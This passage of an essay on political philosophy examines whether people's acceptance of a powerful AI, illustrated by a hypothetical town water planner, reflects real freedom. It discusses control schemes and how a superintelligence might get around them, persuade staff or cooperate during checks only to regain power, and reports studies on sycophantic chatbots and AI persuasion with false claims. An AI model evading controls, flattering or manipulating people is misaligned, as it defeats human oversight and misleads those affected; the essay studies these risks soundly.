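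Many people would accept a kind but unchecked AI if they were ill, poor or frightened enough. Someone with motor neurone disease may reasonably care more about a cure than about who could overrule whom. An AI that restrained armies, abusive officials and violent husbands might give most people more choices than they have ever had. People who think freedom means not being interfered with could say the AI had made them freer. Many people already put up with power they can't control if it is useful and seldom harms them. The AI might satisfy non-obstruction by leaving everyone better able to reach their goals, yet still dominate them in Pettit's sense.

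Pettit once conceded that perhaps only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain the republic he recommends. Luck thinks this may be just a figure of speech, but one that works because such beings seem harder to corrupt than we are. Someone who has lived under corrupt officials might find that a strong argument for welcoming a powerful AI.

Wozniak was optimistic because he thought robots cleverer than us would realise they needed us. If they did need us, we would have something to withhold, and we would be more like partners than pets. His dog has nothing he needs, except perhaps its company. It eats steak because he decided it should, and it could do nothing if he went back to tinned food.

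Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* also argues for welcoming such machines, but only those that someone else can still regulate. The essay predicts that machines will come to run companies and will serve people better than human managers do, at least for a while, because they must earn money and obey the law. It warns that a superintelligence at the head of a government would be much more dangerous, since governments make their own laws.

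Whether people should welcome a kind but unchecked AI depends on their alternatives. Someone who would otherwise die young or live under a tyrant has good reason to welcome it. A town should probably choose a slightly worse planner that it can dismiss, if one is available, because it would get most of the benefits and keep its freedom.

### A veto that works

The simplest way to keep that freedom would be for people to retain the power to overrule or remove the AI. Rost examines a hypothetical arrangement of this kind, in which a constitution gives a superintelligence authority over a few matters. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve its role, and its authority expires unless they renew it periodically. Rost also assumes that the superintelligence is at least trying to do its job.

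He still finds that the AI fails the test of non-domination, because people could have the formal authority to override it but be unable to do so in practice. Legislators do have practical control over central banks. They can't set interest rates as well as central bankers can, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and replace her. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. Rost argues that with a superintelligence they would all weaken together, because each requires people who can judge its work for themselves.

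The European Union has a check that looks stronger than it is. National parliaments can object that a proposed law should be left to member states. In 2012 twelve of them objected to a proposal on collective action by workers, and the European Commission withdrew it. But the Commission said it did so because governments did not support the proposal, and the rules would have allowed it to go ahead anyway. A right to object that the stronger party may ignore would not satisfy Pettit, and the water board could easily end up with such a right.

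Rost describes several ways a superintelligence might accept correction. Its makers might get it to value correction, or it might conclude on its own that keeping people's trust is wise. Both would be welcome, but neither meets Pettit's standard, because people would still depend on what the AI wanted. The standard requires an AI that can't get around the controls, either because of how people have built it or because it isn't capable enough. Rost notes that nobody has shown how to build such controls for a superintelligence, and that an AI not capable enough to get around them wouldn't be a superintelligence.

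He concludes that better institutions won't be enough to deal with permanent domination by something far cleverer than us, and that political philosophy needs new theory for this problem. That may be too pessimistic, because ability and power are different things. A chess program that can beat everyone in town can still be unplugged. If only the board's staff can close the valve, the hill is protected however clever the planner is. Pettit's definition concerns "certain choices", so people can be secure in some choices but not others. It is still uncertain whether a superintelligence could persuade or trick the staff into closing the valve for it.

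### Several AIs instead of one

Rost analyses a single superintelligence, but he suggests that any workable plan would need several that check each other. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) go further and propose treating advanced AI as a fourth power in society, alongside people, the state and businesses. They draw on James Madison, who helped design the American system in which branches of government restrain one another. People could refuse to use an AI, the state could ban it or switch it off, and firms could limit its abilities. AI would in turn check the other three.

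These checks suit AI that still depends on the people around it. Residents can't refuse to use the only planner that can run the water supply the way they can refuse to use a chatbot. The proposal also assumes a liberal democracy in which the other powers can already restrain one another.

Having several planners would make abuse less likely. Suppose the town has three, any one of which can block the others, and each has a 10 percent chance of going along with a plan to exploit the residents. If these chances are independent, the chance that all three go along is 1 in 1,000. If the same company trained them all and they share a flaw, that chance could be close to 10 percent.

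But even a chance of one in a thousand does not give the residents control. If the three planners could together do as they liked, the residents would have three masters who watched one another. This might be much better than having one, just as a small country is safer when its powerful neighbours are rivals, but the residents would be safe only as long as the planners didn't make a deal.

The arrangement would meet Pettit's standard if the planners couldn't act without human support. Suppose two planners always disagreed about rationing, and neither could open a valve until a jury of residents had chosen between their schedules. The jurors would only have to judge the two cases, not draft a schedule themselves, and each planner would have an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. The jurors would have real power as long as they could follow the argument and the planners remained rivals.

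### Rules for a stronger party

A constitution might bind an AI as it binds a president. Rost's example of a limit that worked is the dictator of the Roman Republic, who held emergency powers for at most six months and could not change the constitution. In 458 BC, Cincinnatus took the post, ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. But he was one man, and the people around him could have made him regret staying on. An AI whose term had ended would leave only if it wanted to or if somebody could force it to.

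Its powers might also grow without it breaking any rule. Rost describes three ways this could happen. Voters could give it another job each time it did the last one well, it could step in during a crisis and get approval afterwards, or it could take on neighbouring problems because nobody knows exactly where its job ends. The town's planner could move from water to sewers, then to roads, and then to deciding where people may build, with a proper vote each time. No single vote would put it in control of the town, but eventually the town could hardly function if voters removed it.

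Different rules would deal with each route. The board could require a referendum before the planner took on a new service, let any emergency powers lapse after thirty days, and ask an outside court to decide what counted as water. It could also make the lease expire every two years unless members voted to renew it. Residents could appeal to a person who could change the schedule, and the engineers could run the pumps by hand for a week every winter.

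With all this in place, today's planner would probably not dominate the town. But a later version might be able to get around the same rules, so the board would have to keep checking that they worked. The winter week would show whether the pumps and the engineers could manage alone. It would reveal less about the planner, which might cooperate every winter because it would be back in charge when the week ended.

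## Whether people's acceptance can be taken at face value

A poll can record that people accept a powerful AI without showing why they do. Suppose that in the fifteenth year of the lease the treasurer, who used to sign the planner's proposals with a bad conscience, tells a pollster that he is glad to have the planner. He may have learned that it deserves his approval. But he may also have given up, heard too many of the planner's own briefings, or agreed to so many small changes that he no longer notices what the board has lost.

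### Making peace with what can't be changed

Psychologists have two theories that make conflicting predictions about how people respond when someone restricts their freedom. According to reactance theory, people want the lost freedom more and try to get it back. In one early experiment, people rated a record as much more desirable once they learned that they couldn't choose it as a gift. Research on rationalization suggests that people instead persuade themselves that the restriction is good, or that they never cared much about what they lost. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) proposes that the response depends on how certain the restriction seems.

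In their first experiment, 76 students read that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing else. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. The rest read that it would take effect only if most officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the group that read nothing else, students told the law was certain liked lower limits more, and students told it might not pass liked them less. The second difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it was clear among students who often drove in the city. Those who seldom drove showed neither effect.

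The second experiment asked 258 Americans about a ban on using a phone while driving. Half read about a ban in the United States and half about one in India. People who thought a ban at home was sure to take effect said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them. Those who thought officials might still vote it down said it mattered more, even if the chance of that was quite small. A ban that was sure to take effect in India didn't influence people's answers, which suggests that they weren't simply assuming a ban must be sensible if it was certain.

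The groups were small, with about 25 people in each condition of the first experiment and 32 in the second, and nobody lost anything very important. Laurin and colleagues also doubt that people would rationalize a restriction that was sudden or abhorrent enough, such as a law letting the state arrange all marriages.

If the pattern holds for AI, resistance to the planner should peak while people still think they can stop it. In the third year a resident's anger might still achieve something, but once the engineers have retired it would achieve nothing. Laurin explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With* that it makes sense to want something more if that motivates a fight one might win, and to give up if one can't win. So residents could be calmest when they have the least control. The software company would also have a reason to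 make the planner look permanent long before it was.

This kind of calm may not last. Laurin and colleagues, writing during the Arab uprisings of 2011, suggested that people who had rationalized their own government might turn against it after seeing a similar one fall. If a nearby town dismissed its planner and still had clean water, people who had seemed content for years might start going to board meetings.

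But feeling helpless doesn't always make people content. Elsa, the German actor, and Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, both thought they could do nothing to stop AI, but neither seems to have become happier about it.

### The day a rule takes effect

A restriction can start to feel unavoidable simply because it has taken effect. Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, tested this with three real events, which are described in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*. In San Francisco, people surveyed just after a ban on selling plastic water bottles took effect viewed it more favourably than people surveyed just before. After Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, smokers gave lower estimates than before of how much of their smoking they had done in those places, as if they had given up less.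 Americans viewed Donald Trump's presidency more favourably in the three days after his first inauguration than they had before it, including many who had wanted someone else to win and thought he had performed badly on the day.

Three days is too short to learn much about a presidency, so experience can't easily explain the change. Laurin concludes that polls about a proposed policy overestimate how much opposition will remain once it starts. If she is right, today's surveys about a future superintelligence may overstate how many people would still oppose one after it arrived. But that drop in opposition would reflect how people adjust, so it wouldn't be evidence that the AI was good for them.

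Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025) found a similar pattern with much larger samples. Their paper, *Understanding and reducing opposition to system-level policies*, uses survey data from 49,674 people and six experiments with 4,629. According to IFLScience, the researchers asked half the participants in the experiments about measures that had yet to begin, and told the other half that the same measures were already in force. People reacted more negatively to measures that had not begun. This is not a direct replication of Laurin's studies, and the researchers explain the result differently. They think people focus on their own losses before a policy begins and so overlook its benefits to society. The British Psychological Society adds that the researchers didn't account for trust in government, which might matter a great deal for a policy on AI.

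The size of the shift also varies. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing*, American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court decided Roe v. Wade, but the Court's decision to legalise same-sex marriage changed attitudes less.

The reasons people rationalize are less certain than the fact that they do. Cognitive dissonance, the best-known theory, holds that people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have done, especially if they chose to do it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that when many laboratories jointly repeated a classic test of this, attitudes changed whether or not participants had acted by choice. So we can't rely on the theory to predict who will come to accept an AI, or how quickly.

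A bottle ban and an inauguration also take effect on specific dates. The planner's influence grew over several years, and there was no single day when the board stopped deciding. Nobody knows whether people rationalize a gradual change more slowly or just never notice that there is anything to rationalize.

### Feeling powerless

If people rationalize what they can't change, we might expect those with the least power to approve most strongly of the system they live under. *A Sense of Powerlessness Fosters System Justification* (van der Toorn et al., 2015) offers some evidence for this. American employees who depended more on their job for money saw their supervisor's authority as more legitimate. In experiments, people prompted to feel powerless defended the social system more strongly, even after reading explanations of race, class and gender gaps that criticised it.

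But in *Do the Disadvantaged Legitimize the Social System?*, Brandt (2013) found no such general tendency among 151,794 people in long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey. Across many years and countries, low-status groups on average supported the system about as much as high-status groups, or less.

Both results could be right, because being poor is different from feeling dependent. A poor tenant may think the system is rigged and that her tenants' union can beat it. The experiments also measured a feeling that researchers had created a few minutes earlier, while Brandt's respondents had lived with their disadvantages for years and had time to become angry. The overshadowed members of a town might therefore defend the planner if they felt they depended on it, but low status alone would be a weak reason to expect their approval, or to dismiss it if they gave it.

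### An adviser that takes your side

An AI can make people approve of it without anyone intending this. Chatbots often agree with their users too readily and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49 percent more often on average. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51 percent of the time.

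The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. The chatbots all used the same model, but the researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint of the same paper).

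People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated it 8 percent higher for competence and 9 percent higher for integrity, and said they were more likely to use it again. The other chatbot was instructed to find fault, which may explain part of this gap. The experiments had no neutral version, so they can't separate how much people like flattery from how much they dislike criticism.

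If the planner began every briefing by praising the board's shrewd questions, the members would probably trust it more, even though it would be no better at reducing leaks. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it. If the company trained the planner on the members' ratings and they rated flattering briefings higher, the planner would learn to flatter.

### Losing an argument to a machine

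The planner could also simply argue well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing language models with human persuaders, which included 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI without knowing which, then rated it again. The researchers measured how much more these participants' ratings changed than those of people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

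| Human persuaders | How far they moved people (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI beat the debaters even after they were coached, although they had every advantage the researchers could think of. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win a £1,000 prize. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had already beaten them and looked at what it would have said in their place.

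The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims persuaded people more, and the number of claims predicted this better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants could hardly tell when their partner gave them false information.

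In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and an AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

When the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. A resident who had one long conversation about renewing the lease would probably drift back towards her old opinion. But she might talk to the planner's help desk every week, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect.

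The researchers gave these models a position or a charity to promote, so none of them was arguing for itself. People might be more suspicious of an AI that defended its own lease. It also isn't always wrong to change someone's mind with a lot of information. If the planner gives a resident 37 true facts about the pipes and she decides to keep the planner, she may have good reason to. But she might have been just as impressed if a third of those facts had been false.

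### Many welcome steps

People could also lose their influence by giving it up a little at a time and liking each step, which is the main concern of Kulveit and colleagues. They argue that a firm or government that relies on people may lose out to rivals that use cheaper and better AI, so each has a reason to switch even if none of them wants the overall result. Losses in one area then make it harder to resist in others. For example, workers who no longer earn much have less money for a political campaign against the firms that replaced them.

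People could welcome each change but not the combined result. This would not happen if they judged every change by the same standards and counted all its harms, because a series of improvements would then add up to an improvement. But people may make choices that harm their neighbours, as when everyone uses a chatbot that makes its owner more powerful. Their standards may also shift as they get used to each change, or they may overlook a harm because it comes late.

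Suppose the town hands ten services to the planner, one at a time, and each saves a household $80 a year. At some point the town also loses its ability to dismiss the company, which is worth $1,000 a year to the household, but nobody knows which service will make the difference. The whole series saves $800 and costs $1,000. A careful resident would refuse the first step, because a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 is worse than a certain gain of $80. A resident who waits for signs of trouble would see savings and no harm, and would grow more confident with each step even though the risk of the next one was rising.

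People may also judge the planner more leniently once it runs a service. *Social change requires more justification than maintaining the status quo* (2024) reports three studies in which people required stronger reasons to change an arrangement than to keep it. Residents may therefore want a very good reason to remove the planner, even if they once wanted one to bring it in.

There are several replies to Kulveit and colleagues. Jedlička expects people to see such a change coming and react. The votes against data centres in 2026 show that people can organise early, even if most of those voters were thinking about bills and noise. People could also ask an AI what the steps add up to. An AI could have warned the town about the $1,000 before the first vote, though residents would want that advice from someone other than the company selling the planner.

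People may also look back over the whole series of handovers and be happy with it. Someone who has handed over her taxes, her route to work and the town's pipes may not miss any of them.

### The fox and the grapes

The philosopher Jon Elster gave a reason to doubt such contentment in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title refers to the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference, one that changes to fit what is possible without the person intending it. He asked why we should judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants if a lack of options has already shaped those wants. The treasurer may have stopped wanting to decide because he no longer can. If so, his contentment is weak evidence in the planner's favour.

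Elster did not think every such change was suspect. Someone can deliberately train herself to want less, or learn from experience that she likes something new. He suggested that learning tends to be irreversible, while an adaptive preference may change back when the old options return. A fox who had tasted the grapes and disliked them would leave them alone even if he could reach them.

But it is disrespectful to tell people that they only think they are content, and people with more power have often said this to people with less. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to dismissing disabled people's reports of good lives as mere adaptation. Doing so assumes that disability makes a life worse, which is what those reports dispute. It would be just as unfair to assume that nobody could really be happy with the planner and then ignore every resident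 who said she was.

Doubting only the people who are content is also one-sided. In the phone experiment, people who faced a ban that might fail reported caring more about using a phone while driving than people who had read about no ban did. The treasurer may likewise have exaggerated how much he cared about making decisions when he had just begun to lose that power in the first year. If so, his early anger is no more reliable a guide to what he values than his later contentment.

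We should look at how people formed their opinions of an AI, and apply the same checks to supporters and opponents. This is fairer than accepting everything they say or explaining away only the answers we dislike.

### Four tests of endorsement

A person's endorsement of an AI is better evidence that the AI deserves it if she gave it beforehand, could have refused, would keep it after learning how it was formed, and would have given a different one if her goals had been different. An endorsement that fails some of these tests can still be sincere, and even correct.

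People who approve of an AI before it arrives can't be making the best of being stuck with it, but they approve only of what they've been told about. People who vote for an AI that plans pipe repairs haven't agreed to let it run the courts as well. People born later never get to vote. And prior approval is free of the AI's influence only if the AI didn't help write the case for it.

*Refusal was possible.* A legal right to say no is not enough, as the treasurer's reluctant signature showed. A secret ballot with a competent human team standing by would pass this test, but only if the vote would settle the matter. A faint hope of escape may distort opinion in the other direction, as it did in the phone experiment.

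*It survives learning how it was formed.* The experiments by Cheng and colleagues only partly test this. In one, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the replies they read, and told others that an AI had written the same replies. People trusted the supposed AI less, yet flattery swayed them about as much. But they had learned only who wrote the replies, not that the author would have approved of almost anything they did. In the live-chat experiment, the researchers revealed the instructions only after participants had given their ratings, so we don't know how many would have changed them. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues suggest that people might like flattery less once they recognized it as flattery.

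The test can also be too strict or too lenient. Many good opinions have embarrassing origins, and a resident who first supported the planner because her sister did may have found better reasons since. But someone may also learn exactly how an AI won her over and still be under its influence.

People's acceptance of a powerful AI is easier to take at face value if it would have differed had they had different goals. Turner proposed a test for manipulation that applies here. Suppose someone asks an AI to help her choose shoes. If she would have ended up with blue ones no matter what she wanted at the start, the AI has probably manipulated her.

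This works well for shoes but needs care elsewhere. A maths teacher brings every pupil to the same theorem without manipulating any of them, because the theorem is true whatever they want. AI B, the planner that raised the scores for low bills, a healthy river and new houses, would deserve approval from residents with any of those goals. So universal approval doesn't show that something is wrong. It is more useful to ask whether people would object if the planner served their goals badly. If the river dried up and the residents who cared most about it still praised the planner, their praise would have some cause other than its results.

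### The board after three years and after fifteen

The tests give different results depending on the member and the year. For example, the results for the chair, who endorses the planner in the third year, differ from those for the treasurer, who says in the fifteenth year that he has come to like it.

| Test | Chair, third year | Treasurer, fifteenth year |
|---|---|---|
| Given beforehand | Yes, for planning pipes | No, he had doubts from the start |
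| Refusal was possible | Yes, the engineers could take over | No, unless the town accepts dirty water |
| Survives learning how it was formed | Probably, as far as the taste of the water goes | Unknown |
| Would differ with different goals | Probably | Doubtful |

The chair's acceptance is credible mainly because she wanted something she can check. The water was brown and is now clean. Even if she learned that the company had tuned its briefings to flatter the board into renewing the lease, she could still check the water at her tap. If it had stayed brown, she would presumably have complained. Her approval of the rationing schedule is less credible, because she knows about the hill district's needs mostly from the planner.

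The treasurer wanted elected members to make the decisions. They now make fewer than ever, and he approves, so his approval doesn't seem to follow from his original goal. He may have rationalized, or he may have learned from fifteen years of good water that the goal mattered less than he thought. A survey can't distinguish these explanations, but Elster's point about reversal suggests a trial that might. The town could give the board a competent team of engineers for a year, let it draft its own plans, and then ask the treasurer what he preferred. If he still wanted the planner, the other members would have good reason to believe him.

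The trial would probably cause extra leaks in the town. It would also need engineers who still knew how to run the system, so the board would have to start paying for it many years before anyone wanted the answer.
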